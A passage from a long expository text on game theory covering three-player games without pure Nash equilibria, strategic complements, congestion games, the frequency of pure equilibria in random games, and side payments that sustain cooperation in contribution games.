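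The theorem fails with three choices. Suppose three players each play rock-paper-scissors against both of the others, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If all three choose rock, any of them gains by switching to paper. If two choose rock and one chooses paper, a rock player improves from −1 to 0 by switching to scissors. If two choose rock and one chooses scissors, the scissors player improves from −2 to 2 by switching to paper. If all three choose differently, the rock player improves from 0 to 1 by switching to scissors. The other profiles are the same up to renaming, so there is no pure equilibrium. For two players, *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* shows that a symmetric zero-sum game lacks a pure equilibrium only if it is a generalized form of rock-paper-scissors.

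The theorem also fails if the gains differ between players, even if each player still cares only about how many others choose A. Suppose player 1 wants A only if somebody else has chosen it, player 2 wants A only if nobody else has, and player 3 never wants A. If nobody has chosen A, player 2 switches to it and player 1 follows. Player 2 then goes back to B, player 1 does the same, and the cycle repeats.

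This example combines a player whose gain rises as more others choose A with one whose gain falls. If all three players' gains fall, the game is a congestion game with two resources, and Milchtaich proves that improving moves must end. If the moves formed a cycle, some player's move would bring B to its most crowded. That player preferred B at its most crowded to A at its least crowded, so they would never want to move back, and the cycle could not close. If all three gains rise, the choices are strategic complements, and a pure equilibrium exists for a different reason.

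Rotational symmetry is not enough for the theorem. The ring in which each player wants to differ from the next stays the same when everybody moves one place around it, yet it has no pure equilibrium. The proof fails because d(1) no longer has a single value. When exactly one of the other two players shows heads, the gain from showing heads depends on which one it is.

### Strategic complements

Choices are *strategic complements* if they can be ordered from low to high and a player's gain from moving higher never falls when the others move higher. The Stag Hunt is an example, because hunting stag becomes more attractive as more of the others do it. Games with strategic complements are also called supermodular.

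Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, gives a step-by-step existence proof in an appendix. All players start at their lowest choice, and in each round they all move to their lowest best response to the previous round's profile. Nobody moves down, because the others have only moved up. Since there are finitely many choices, the process must stop, and when it does, every player is playing a best response.

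Suppose three firms are deciding whether to adopt a technical standard. Firm 1 wants to adopt it whatever the others do, firm 2 only if at least one other firm does, and firm 3 only if both others do. Starting from no adoption, firm 1 adopts in the first round, firm 2 in the second and firm 3 in the third. The procedure reaches a pure equilibrium, in which all three adopt, even though the firms' payoffs are asymmetric.

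The general result behind this proof is Tarski's fixed-point theorem of 1955. It applies to a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Any order-preserving map from such a set to itself leaves at least one element unchanged. Unlike the theorem Nash used, Tarski's does not require continuity, so it can guarantee a fixed point among the pure profiles.

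Starting from the highest choices instead leads downward to the highest equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the procedure finds "all hare" from below and "all stag" from above. If every player also benefits when the others move higher, the highest equilibrium is the best one for everyone. A player there does at least as well as they would by switching to their choice from any lower equilibrium, and that switch would leave them at least as well off as in the lower equilibrium because the others have moved up.

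Even the best equilibrium may be worse for every player than another profile. The contribution game meets the definition because the gain from paying never falls when others pay, but with returns of 0.6, nobody pays in its only equilibrium.

A single player who wants to go against the others can break the condition, as in the ring game. If two players in a ring want to differ, swapping the names of heads and tails on one or more coins restores the condition. By the parity rule, no such renaming can restore it in the ring game.

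A ring in which each player wants to match the next has strategic complements but no potential, even of the weaker kind. Starting from (H, H, T), players 2, 3 and 1 can switch in that order, twice over, each gaining 1 per switch, and play passes through all six mixed profiles before returning to the start. The game still has two pure equilibria, "all heads" and "all tails". Strategic complements can therefore guarantee a pure equilibrium in a game that has no potential.

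Some games that mix complements with their opposite, substitutes, still have pure equilibria. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* proves this for games in which each player's best response rises with a weighted combination of the others' choices. The weights may be negative and may depend on what other players do, but the influence between any two players must be reciprocal. The ring game lacks this reciprocity, because player 1 responds to player 2 but player 2 responds only to player 3. If three players each want to differ from both others, influence is reciprocal, and two heads and one tail is an equilibrium.

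### Congestion with different tastes

Rosenthal's potential requires every player to value a resource equally. Milchtaich proves that a pure equilibrium exists even when players value resources differently, provided that each player uses one resource, a resource's payoff to each player never rises with the number of users, and all users add equally to the crowding.

The proof adds players one at a time. Suppose the players already in the game are in equilibrium and a newcomer picks their best resource, which now has one extra user. Only players on that resource can have a new reason to leave. If one of them moves to a better resource, that resource now has the extra user, and the rest return to their earlier numbers. The player who moved chose a resource at its most crowded over others at their least crowded, so that player will not want to move again before the next newcomer arrives. Each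 player moves at most once per newcomer, so with three players the procedure takes at most six steps, including the newcomers' own choices.

The result holds even though best responses can cycle if the players move in certain orders, as they can in Milchtaich's example with two equilibria. It also fits a simple experiment he cites from 1979, in which the biologist Manfred Milinski fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank. On average, the fish divided themselves in proportion to the food, so none could feed faster by changing ends.

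The guarantee does not extend to players who choose routes made up of several resources. Milchtaich (2015) reports that every finite game can be written as a network congestion game with player-specific costs. That includes the ring game, so such networks have no general guarantee.

### Congestion with different weights

The same 2015 paper reports that every finite game can also be written as a network congestion game with weighted players, even if all players face the same cost functions. Guaranteeing a pure equilibrium with weighted players therefore requires restricting the cost functions or the available routes.

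Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, study games in which each player chooses a set of facilities, and a facility's cost per unit of weight depends on the total weight using it. A player's cost for each chosen facility is this unit cost multiplied by the player's weight. Harks and Klimm determine which families of cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game that uses only those functions, whatever the weights and the available sets of facilities.

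With three or more players, only two kinds of family of continuous cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium. One consists of linear functions, ax + b, where x is the load. The other consists of exponentials, ae^(φx) + b, where a and b can vary between facilities but φ must be the same for all of them. For any other family, some three-player game has no pure equilibrium, although many games with those costs will have one.

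Rosenthal's method suggests why these two survive. If players arrive at a facility one by one, the sum of the costs they incur on arrival can serve as a potential only if it does not depend on the order of arrival. When the cost per unit of weight equals the load, players with weights 1 and 2 incur a total of 1 + 6 = 7 if the lighter one arrives first and 4 + 3 = 7 if the heavier one does. When the cost per unit is the square of the load, the totals are 1 + 18 = 19 and 8 + 9 = 17, so the construction fails.

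With exponential costs the order matters too, but rescaling fixes this. When a player of weight w arrives, e^(φx) rises by a fraction 1 − e^(−φw) of its new value. This fraction depends only on w and φ, so if φ is the same everywhere, one scaling factor per player turns the increases into a potential.

The condition is weaker for two players. Their cost functions need only be monotonic, meaning that each never decreases or never increases, and any two that are not constant must differ only by a constant factor and an added constant. Network engineers often model the delay on a link as 1/(u − x), where u is its capacity. Harks and Klimm point out that two players always have a pure equilibrium if all the links have the same capacity, but some three-player games with identical delay functions have none.

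Some of the guarantees lost by adding a third player return if each player uses only one facility. If each facility's cost is the same for all players and never falls with load, there is always a pure equilibrium from which no group of players can all gain by moving together. Harks and Klimm also allow costs to fall with load at some facilities and rise at others. A pure equilibrium then exists if every player may use every facility, but they give a three-player game where access differs between players and no pure equilibrium exists.

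In Milchtaich's weighted game with no pure equilibrium, congestion lowers some players' payoffs much faster than others'. On resource Y, for example, player 1's payoff falls only a fifteenth as fast as player 2's. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* (Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues, 2007) studies the case in which players on a resource share one delay function and differ only by a constant, such as a fixed personal cost of using it.

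With three players who each choose one resource, such a game always has a pure equilibrium. Mavronicolas and colleagues show that a three-player game can lack a pure equilibrium only if it allows a particular cycle of best responses, and that player-specific constants rule out this cycle. Other cycles can still occur, so a sequence of best responses may never end. With four players, a pure equilibrium may not exist, even if all the resources have the same delay function and the players' costs differ only by added constants.

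### Luckraz's general conditions

Luckraz's paper with the complements proof is the latest attempt to derive many of these guarantees from a few general conditions, but its main general theorems are false as stated. The ring game is a counterexample to them.

The paper's path-independence formula is meant to be the four-cycle test. In the correct version, for players i and j, i's gain from moving first plus j's gain from moving second equals j's gain from moving first plus i's gain from moving second. The formula in the main text attributes all four gains to player i, but the one in the appendix is correct.

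A related formula covers games in which payoffs depend on a player's own choice and the total of all players' choices, but it omits the effect of a player's own choice on the total. One of Luckraz's own examples therefore passes the test, even though it is a two-player public good game with no exact potential. Player 1 values one unit of the good at 3 and two units at 4, while player 2 values them at 1 and 5. If having no units is worth 0, the second unit adds 2 less than the first for player 1 and 3 more for player 2. An exact potential requires these differences to be equal, but the printed formula gives zero for both players.

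The errors in the general theorems are more serious. One theorem requires a game to have several scoring functions such that every profitable deviation raises some weighted sum of them. Since the weights may differ from one deviation to the next, every finite game meets this condition if the scores are the players' payoffs and all the weight is on the player who deviates. The theorem would then wrongly imply that every finite game has a pure equilibrium. The proof adds up the weights for all the deviations and assumes that each deviation raises the combined score, but a deviation that raises one player's payoff can lower the others'.

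Luckraz uses this theorem to claim that improving moves must end in every *unilaterally competitive* game, where any change that benefits the mover hurts everybody else. But matching pennies is such a game, and its improving moves never end. The theorem about strategic complements is still true, but only the separate proof in the appendix, which does not rely on this argument, establishes it.

Another theorem requires that, at each profile, the profitable deviations either all raise the total payoff or all lower it. In the ring game, tiny changes to the payoffs can make all eight totals different without reversing any arrow. Each profile on the cycle has only one profitable deviation, so the condition holds there, and every deviation from the other two profiles raises the total. The hypotheses hold, but the game has no pure equilibrium because the total can rise at one step of the cycle and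 fall at the next. The theorem becomes true if it requires the same direction at every profile, since the total payoff, or its negative, is then a potential.

A weaker idea unifies many of the guarantees. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* defines a weak potential, which has to increase along at least one sequence of improving moves from each starting profile. Several large families of games have a weak potential, and every finite game with one has a pure equilibrium.

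### How hard it is to check

None of these conditions is needed for a game given as a small table, because every profile can be checked directly. A 2×2×2 game takes twelve payoff comparisons. Three players with ten choices each have 1,000 profiles, and each profile takes 27 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer. The conditions are useful when the payoffs are not fully known, or when one argument has to cover a whole family of games.

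These conditions also matter for games too large to write out. Thirty players with two choices each have more than a billion profiles, but the game may have a short description if each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Milchtaich's 2015 paper cites a proof that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. This holds even if each player has at most two choices, two possible payoffs and two other players who affect their payoff.

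Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists can be hard even with few players. *On the complexity of pure Nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* (2007) shows that the problem is NP-complete for these games even with two players, because a short description of a network can contain a vast number of routes. If the number of resources is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some power of the description's size.

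A pure equilibrium may be hard to find even when one is guaranteed to exist. The same paper considers networks in which all players have the same delay functions but each may use only certain links. These games always have a pure equilibrium, but with just three players, finding one is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of finding a solution that no small change can improve.

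## How often random three-player games lack a pure equilibrium

The ring game is a three-player game with no pure equilibrium, but a single example doesn't show whether such games are rare. One way to find out is to draw payoffs at random and count how many of the resulting games lack a pure equilibrium. Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, defined a random game as one whose payoffs are all independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

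In a 2×2×2 game, each edge of the best-response cube compares two payoffs of one player, and each of the 24 payoffs belongs to exactly one edge. The twelve arrows are therefore independent and equally likely to point either way, so all 2¹² = 4,096 arrow patterns are equally likely, whatever the distribution of payoffs. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fact for games of any size.

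### Counting the patterns

A corner is a pure equilibrium when all three of its arrows point toward it, which happens with probability 1/8, so the average number of pure equilibria across the eight corners is exactly 1. Because some patterns of arrows have several, others must have none.

Dresher used inclusion and exclusion to find how often at least one corner is an equilibrium. Summing the probabilities for single corners counts a pattern with two equilibria twice, so we subtract the probabilities for pairs of corners, add back those for triples, and so on. Neighbouring corners can't both be equilibria, because the arrow between them points to only one, so any two equilibria differ in the choices of at least two players.

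The cube has 28 pairs of corners, of which 12 are neighbours and 16 are not. If no two corners in a set of three or four are neighbours, the corners must all have an even number of heads or all have an odd number. Each of these groups has four corners, so there are eight such triples and two such sets of four. If no two of t corners are neighbours, they are all equilibria only when 3t arrows point in particular directions, which happens with probability 1/8ᵗ.

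| Corners in the set | Number of sets | Probability for each | Sum of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/512 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/4,096 | 1/2,048 |

The probability of at least one pure equilibrium is 1 − 1/4 + 1/64 − 1/2,048, or 3,134/4,096. The remaining 962 patterns, 23.5% of the total, have none.

The same sums give the full distribution. Two patterns have four equilibria. Summing over the eight triples gives 64 patterns, but this counts each pattern with four equilibria four times, once for each triple it contains, so 64 − 8 = 56 patterns have exactly three. Similar corrections give 844 patterns with exactly two equilibria and 2,232 with exactly one.

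| Pure equilibria | Patterns out of 4,096 | Share | Share in the limit of large games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 962 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 2,232 | 54.5% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 844 | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 56 | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 2 | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The simplest counterexamples account for 104 of the 962 patterns. The ring can run in two directions, and four of the eight combinations of matching and differing fail the parity test, so the ring game accounts for 8. Matching pennies with a bystander accounts for the other 96, because there are three possible bystanders, two ways to assign the opponents' roles, and sixteen ways to point the bystander's arrows. In most of the remaining patterns, at least one player's best response depends on both of the other players' choices.

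Potential functions explain why a pure equilibrium exists in only some of the patterns that have one. By a standard formula from graph theory, 1,862 patterns contain no cycle of arrows, which is the condition for a potential of the weaker kind. The other 1,272 patterns with a pure equilibrium contain a cycle, so they have no such potential.

Games in which each player's payoffs depend on only one other player's choice are much more likely to have a pure equilibrium. Suppose that player 1's payoffs depend only on the choices of players 1 and 2, player 2's on those of players 2 and 3, and player 3's on those of players 3 and 1. Four cases are then equally likely for each player: wanting to match the other player, wanting to differ, having heads as a dominant choice, or having tails as a dominant choice. If anyone has a dominant choice, the others can best respond in turn around the ring, which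 produces an equilibrium. With probability 1/8 nobody has one, and the parity rule then rules out an equilibrium half the time. So 1/16 of these games, or 6.25%, have no pure equilibrium.

### Larger games

In a two-player game with two choices each, 2 of the 16 arrow patterns, or 12.5%, have no pure equilibrium. These are the two directions in which the arrows can go around the square. Inclusion and exclusion gives the shares for other small games:

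| Players | Choices each | Share with no pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 29.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 31.1% |
| Limit of large games | | 36.8% |

The average number of equilibria is 1 in every row, but in small games each equilibrium rules out a large share of the other profiles as equilibria, which makes it harder for equilibria to bunch together in a few games. In a 2×2×2 game, an equilibrium rules out three of the other seven profiles, compared with 27 of the other 999 when each player has ten choices.

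As the game grows, this exclusion matters less, and the sums in the inclusion-exclusion formula approach 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on. The probability of no equilibrium therefore approaches 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24 − … = 1/e, or about 36.8%. The number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the usual distribution for a count of many rare and nearly independent events, so the probability of exactly k equilibria approaches 1/(e·k!).

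Goldberg, Goldman and Newman found the two-player formula and its limit in 1968. Dresher extended the result to any number of players in a RAND memorandum later that year, published as a journal article in 1970. He showed that the limit holds as long as the number of choices grows for at least two players. Rinott and Scarsini showed in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games* (2000) that the Poisson limit also holds if the number of choices is fixed and the number of players grows.

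By Dresher's own limit, more than a third of large random games have only mixed equilibria. This seems to contradict his conclusion that mixed strategies are rarely optimal when players have many choices. He had hoped that players would rarely need to randomize, because decision-makers dislike leaving a choice to chance.

### Correlated payoffs

The 23.5% share depends on the assumption that one player's payoffs are unrelated to the others'. Rinott and Scarsini relaxed this assumption by letting the players' payoffs within a profile be correlated, but kept different profiles independent. If the payoffs are normally distributed and the correlation ρ between any two players' payoffs is the same, the effect on a 2×2×2 game is easy to calculate.

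A profile is an equilibrium if three differences are all positive, one for each player's comparison with the neighbouring profile. Any two of these differences have correlation ρ/2. Three normal variables with mean zero and pairwise correlation r are all positive with probability 1/8 + (3/4π) arcsin r. Multiplying by eight profiles gives an average of 1 + (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) pure equilibria:

| Correlation between players' payoffs | Average number of pure equilibria |
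|---|---|
| 1 (identical payoffs) | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 (payoffs always sum to the same total) | 0.52 |

The pairwise correlations between three players' payoffs cannot all be below −0.5. When all three equal −0.5, games are equivalent to zero-sum games, and at least 48% of them have no pure equilibrium, because the share of games with a pure equilibrium cannot exceed the average number of pure equilibria per game. When the players have identical payoffs, every game has a pure equilibrium, since no player gains by leaving the profile that is best for everyone.

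These differences become extreme in large games. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) summarizes Rinott and Scarsini's result that, as games grow, the number of pure equilibria goes to zero with a fixed negative correlation and increases without bound with a fixed positive one. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) shows that the probability of a pure equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of players grows, even if the positive correlation shrinks toward zero in proportion to one over the number of players.

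Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, collect exact formulas for several kinds of two-player game. In a random zero-sum game with n choices each, the probability of a pure equilibrium is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, which is 67% for two choices, 30% for three and about 0.01% for ten. If the players have identical payoffs, the average number of pure equilibria is n²/(2n − 1), or 5.3 with ten choices each.

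A little common interest greatly raises the average number of pure equilibria when players have many choices. *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) starts with independent payoffs and then, at each profile, sets player 2's payoff equal to player 1's with probability p. If p is 10%, the paper's formula gives an average of 1.4 pure equilibria when each player has ten choices and 5.9 when each has a hundred.

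Symmetry also makes equilibria more common. Every symmetric three-player game with two choices per player has a pure equilibrium, and if its six payoffs are random, it has 2.5 on average. The 23.5% of random games with no pure equilibrium are therefore all asymmetric. *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Stanford, 1996) shows that as the number of choices grows, the probability that a random two-player game has a pure equilibrium approaches 77.7% with symmetry, compared with 63.2% without it.

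### Ties and near-equilibria

Continuous distributions rule out ties, but payoffs in practice are often coarse, such as winning or losing. Amiet and colleagues study games with two choices per player and let α be the probability that two payoffs tie. The average number of pure equilibria is (1 + α)ᴺ with N players, or (1 + α)³ with three.

Inclusion and exclusion still works for the cube, but neighbouring corners can now both be equilibria if the player whose strategy differs between them is indifferent. If each payoff is equally likely to take any of ten values, α is 0.1 and 14.1% of games have no pure equilibrium. If each payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, only 0.4% of games have none, and the average number of pure equilibria is almost 3.4.

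Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025) note in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* that a profile in which everybody wins must be an equilibrium, because nobody can improve on winning. With three players and a fair coin flip for each payoff, everybody wins in a given profile with probability 1/8, so about 66% of games have at least one such equilibrium.

Other equilibria exist only because players who would do equally well by switching stay put. In a strict equilibrium, every player would lose by switching. Amiet and colleagues show that the average number of strict equilibria is only (1 − α)ᴺ, which is 1/8 in the three-player coin-flip games. A player with even a slight preference between tied outcomes could therefore eliminate most of the equilibria that ties create.

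Pradelski and Tarbush find that, as the number of players grows, the share of games without a pure equilibrium still approaches 1/e if the number of payoff levels grows faster than the number of players. If it grows more slowly, a pure equilibrium almost always exists. Kultti, Salonen and Vartiainen (2010), in *On the number of pure Nash equilibria in random n-person games*, instead fix the number of players and let the number of choices grow. If each of three players has as many payoff levels as choices, the distribution of the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 3.96, and about 2% of games have none.

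A similar result holds if payoffs are continuous but players ignore small gains. Pradelski and Tarbush define a pure ε-equilibrium as a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. If payoffs are independent, the probability that one exists approaches 1 as the number of players grows, for any fixed ε above zero.

Three players are too few for that limit to apply, but tolerance still makes games with no acceptable profile much rarer. On the cube, a payoff gap of at most ε works like a tie. If payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and players ignore gains of up to 0.1, the share of games with no acceptable profile falls from 23.5% to 8.1%.

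### How often an equilibrium is efficient

A pure equilibrium of a random 2×2×2 game is usually Pareto efficient among the pure profiles. To calculate how often, we can assume that payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, because Pareto efficiency depends only on how each player ranks the profiles.

In equilibrium, each player's payoff is the higher of two independent draws. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the amounts by which the three payoffs fall short of 1. A profile in which only one player switches cannot be better for everyone, because that player does worse there. In each of the other four profiles, two or three players switch, and all three players do better with probability v₁v₂v₃. The equilibrium is therefore efficient with probability (1 − v₁v₂v₃)⁴.

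The average value of vᵏ is 2/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which is 1/3, 1/6, 1/10 and 1/15 for the first four powers. Expanding the expression and averaging gives

1 − 4/27 + 6/216 − 4/1,000 + 1/3,375 ≈ 0.876.

About 87.6% of pure equilibria are efficient, compared with 55.7% of all profiles. Best responding already raises each player's payoff, which leaves less room for a change that benefits all three.

The share falls as the number of choices grows. It is 79.8% with three choices each and approaches about 67% with very many. More choices give each player a higher equilibrium payoff, but they also create many more profiles that might be better for everyone.

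Quattropani and Scarsini (2020), in *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs*, cite Cohen (1998) on how often equilibria, pure or mixed, maximize the players' total payoff. In simulations of two-player games, this probability falls rapidly as players get more choices. The potential gain from cooperation shrinks relative to the best equilibrium but grows sharply relative to the worst, so cooperation becomes more valuable mainly as a way to avoid bad equilibria.

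When three players have two choices each and payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, their total payoff averages 1.5 at an arbitrary profile and 2 at a pure equilibrium. The equilibrium average is below that of the highest total in each game, which is about 2.21.

Quattropani and Scarsini study the average payoff per player in random games with many players and two choices each. If ties are impossible and pure equilibria exist, all of them give nearly the same average, equal to the expected value of the higher of two payoff draws. For uniform payoffs that is 0.667, while their formula gives 0.815 for the profile with the highest average. In such games, players would gain little by choosing carefully among the pure equilibria, but a binding agreement could raise their average payoff by about 22%.

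Which equilibrium the players reach matters much more when payoffs can tie. If payoffs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, almost all pure equilibria in a large game give an average payoff close to 0.67, but the best gives nearly 1 and the worst only about 0.23.

### What the counts cannot show

Random games are a benchmark, and real games do not arise from random draws. Mimun and colleagues write that it is not clear what a natural probability measure on games would be. The share of 2×2×2 games with no pure equilibrium depends heavily on the measure: it is 0.4% under one of the models above and at least 48% under another.

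Independent draws also make some of the most studied games very rare. In the contribution game, every player has a dominant choice, yet all three would be better off if they all did the opposite. A random player has a dominant choice with probability 1/8. Given a dominant choice, the player prefers the opposite profile with probability 1/6, because both of the player's payoffs when the others do the opposite must exceed both payoffs when the others make their dominant choices. A random game therefore has this structure with probability (1/48)³, or about once in 110,000 draws. Games with shared costs or common goods have it much more often, because the same facts determine everyone's payoffs.

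*Group Decisions in Biodiversity Conservation* analyses an applied example with three agents who each control one action. The game has one pure equilibrium, and another outcome would make two of the agents better off and the third no worse off. Such an inefficient equilibrium would be fairly unusual in a randomly drawn game, but a single case can't show how common it is in practice. Collecting published examples would not settle this either, since researchers probably write more often about games in which something goes wrong.

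The counts also don't measure how much players gain by deviating or whether they would find an equilibrium when one exists. Heinrich and colleagues show that players who take turns in a fixed order almost never reach one in large random games.

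## When one player gains by leaving a cooperative agreement

In the contribution game with equal returns of 0.6, all three players would sign an agreement to pay, and each would then gain by breaking it. With unequal returns, some players may not want to sign. Suppose each unit paid returns 1.2 to player 1, 0.7 to player 2 and 0.4 to player 3, and the game is played only once, so no player can reward or punish another later.

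Whatever the others do, player 1 gains 0.2 by paying, while player 2 would lose 0.3 by paying and player 3 would lose 0.6. The only equilibrium therefore has player 1 paying and the other two not paying.

| Who pays | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.6, 1.1, 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 1.4, 1.4, −0.2 | 2.6 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 2.4, 0.4, −0.2 | 2.6 |
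| Player 1 (the equilibrium) | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Player 2 | 1.2, −0.3, 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Player 3 | 1.2, 0.7, −0.6 | 1.3 |
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Full contribution gives the largest total payoff, three times the equilibrium total, but player 3 is worse off than at the equilibrium. The two extra units return only 0.8 to player 3, who gives up 1 to contribute one of them. Every other profile leaves at least one player with less than the equilibrium does, so the equilibrium is Pareto efficient among the eight profiles, and the players would not unanimously agree to leave it.

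### Breaking an agreement and refusing to sign it

An agreement can fail because a player gains by breaking it or because a player never wanted it. The first is true if the player's payoff is higher when it withholds its contribution while the others contribute than when it keeps the agreement, and the second is true if its payoff is higher with no agreement at all.

| Player | No agreement | All three pay | Withholds while the others pay |
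|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Player 1 wants the agreement and would keep it. Player 2 wants it too, but would break it to gain another 0.3. A court that enforced contracts could hold player 2 to the agreement, but player 3 would refuse to sign.

The players could reach an agreement that all three want by leaving one decision to chance. Suppose players 1 and 2 pay and player 3 tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pay. The average payoffs are 2.0, 0.75 and 0.5, so all three do better than in the equilibrium. They would need only a way to enforce the agreement, since player 2 would still gain by withholding, and so would player 3 whenever the coin came up "pay".

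Rong and Halpern (2014), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, offer a formal test of whether each player would want an outcome. Each player's benchmark is the best payoff they can get if the others respond to their choice by settling into an equilibrium among themselves. A "perfect cooperative equilibrium" gives every player at least their benchmark. In the unequal contribution game, the benchmarks are the equilibrium payoffs of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The coin-toss agreement passes the test, but full contribution fails because it gives player 3 less than their benchmark.

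Rong and Halpern also define a version that maximizes the smallest gain any player makes over their benchmark. Here players 1 and 2 pay, and player 3 pays with probability 7/13, which leaves players 2 and 3 each about 0.08 above their benchmarks. Although such an outcome is called an equilibrium, it need not be a Nash equilibrium. For instance, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies. Rong and Halpern reason that a player who deviates may expect the others to start best responding too, but they concede that a game played once has no later rounds in which that could happen.

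### Paying the others to contribute

Player 1 gains 1.2 from each unit another player contributes, which is more than the unit costs player 2 or player 3. If player 1 promises to pay 0.31 to player 2 and 0.61 to player 3, each only if that player contributes, then contributing becomes the dominant choice for all three players and full contribution is the only equilibrium. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are then 1.68, 1.41 and 0.81, all higher than without the payments.

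The payments have to be conditional on player 3 contributing. If player 1 gave player 3 a lump sum of 0.3 for signing, player 3 would end with 0.5 under full contribution and would be willing to sign. But player 3 would keep the 0.3 either way and would still gain 0.6 by withholding. A little over 0.2 is enough to make player 3 want the agreement, but it takes a conditional payment of a little over 0.6 to make player 3 keep to it.

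The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, test this idea by letting players simultaneously announce binding offers of payment before they play the game. They find that players may not choose the offers that lead to an efficient outcome.

In one example, two players can each provide one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. If both provide a unit, each gets 2. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for providing a unit, both providing is an equilibrium.

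However, one player can do better by offering to pay the other slightly more than 1 for every unit either of them provides. The player making this offer then has a reason not to provide a unit, because doing so would mean paying the other player. The other player still provides one, because the payment just covers the loss of 1. The player who changed the offer ends with almost 3 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. Either player could do this, so the efficient offers are not an equilibrium.

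The unequal contribution game avoids this problem because player 1 contributes without being paid. Suppose player 1 offers 0.3 to player 2 and 0.6 to player 3 for contributing, players 2 and 3 offer nothing, and both contribute when indifferent. The payoffs are 1.7, 1.4 and 0.8. Player 1 cannot buy the contributions for less. Given player 1's offers, no profile would give player 2 or player 3 a higher payoff, so neither can gain by making offers. The offers are therefore an equilibrium, and they lead to full contribution.

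Other offers can also be made in equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game survives when players can make offers, including the one in which player 1 contributes alone. This is because a player can commit not to take an action by promising each of the others a large sum if that player takes it. For example, player 3 can promise to pay each of the others 100 if player 3 contributes. To undo this promise, player 1 would have to give player 3 about 200, and would get back only 100. With two players, the recipient can cancel such a promise by handing the money back.

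*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports an experiment with binding payments in asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas. In these games, the payments that support mutual cooperation create a coordination game in which mutual cooperation is only one of the equilibria. This happens when a payment is large enough to keep a player from leaving mutual cooperation but too small to make the player cooperate when the other does not. In the contribution game, the cost of contributing is the same whatever the others do, so a payment that covers it in one case covers it in every case.

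### Who enforces the payments

Player 1 can also gain by breaking the promise to pay players 2 and 3. Once they have contributed, player 1 saves 0.9 by not paying them. This is the sum of the 0.3 and 0.6 that they would have gained by withholding their contributions, so the payments shift the whole incentive to break the agreement to player 1. If players 2 and 3 expect player 1 to default, they will withhold, and player 1 will again contribute alone.

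Jackson and Wilkie assume that the promises are binding and mention reputation, a bond held by a third party, and the courts as ways to enforce them. With a bond, player 1 would deposit 0.9 before play, and the third party would release it to whoever contributed. The third party would have to be trustworthy and able to see who had contributed.

A third party with these powers might be able to enforce the contributions directly. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* argues for agreements that only transfer payoffs, because agreements that dictate actions can be harder to specify or enforce. In the contribution game, payments would also be needed to get player 3 to sign, because a contract that only required everyone to contribute would leave player 3 with 0.2.

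### Projects that need a minimum number of contributors

In Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984), each person either makes a fixed contribution to a public project or contributes nothing, and the project goes ahead only if enough people contribute. Suppose that the completed project is worth 3.6 to player 1, 2.1 to player 2 and 1.2 to player 3, and that contributing still costs 1.

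If the project needs all three players to contribute, full contribution still gives payoffs of 2.6, 1.1 and 0.2. It is now an equilibrium because each player is pivotal, meaning the project fails if that player withholds. Player 3, who would have gained 0.6 by leaving the earlier agreement, now loses 0.2 by leaving. Player 3 also prefers the agreement to having none, because without it everybody gets 0.

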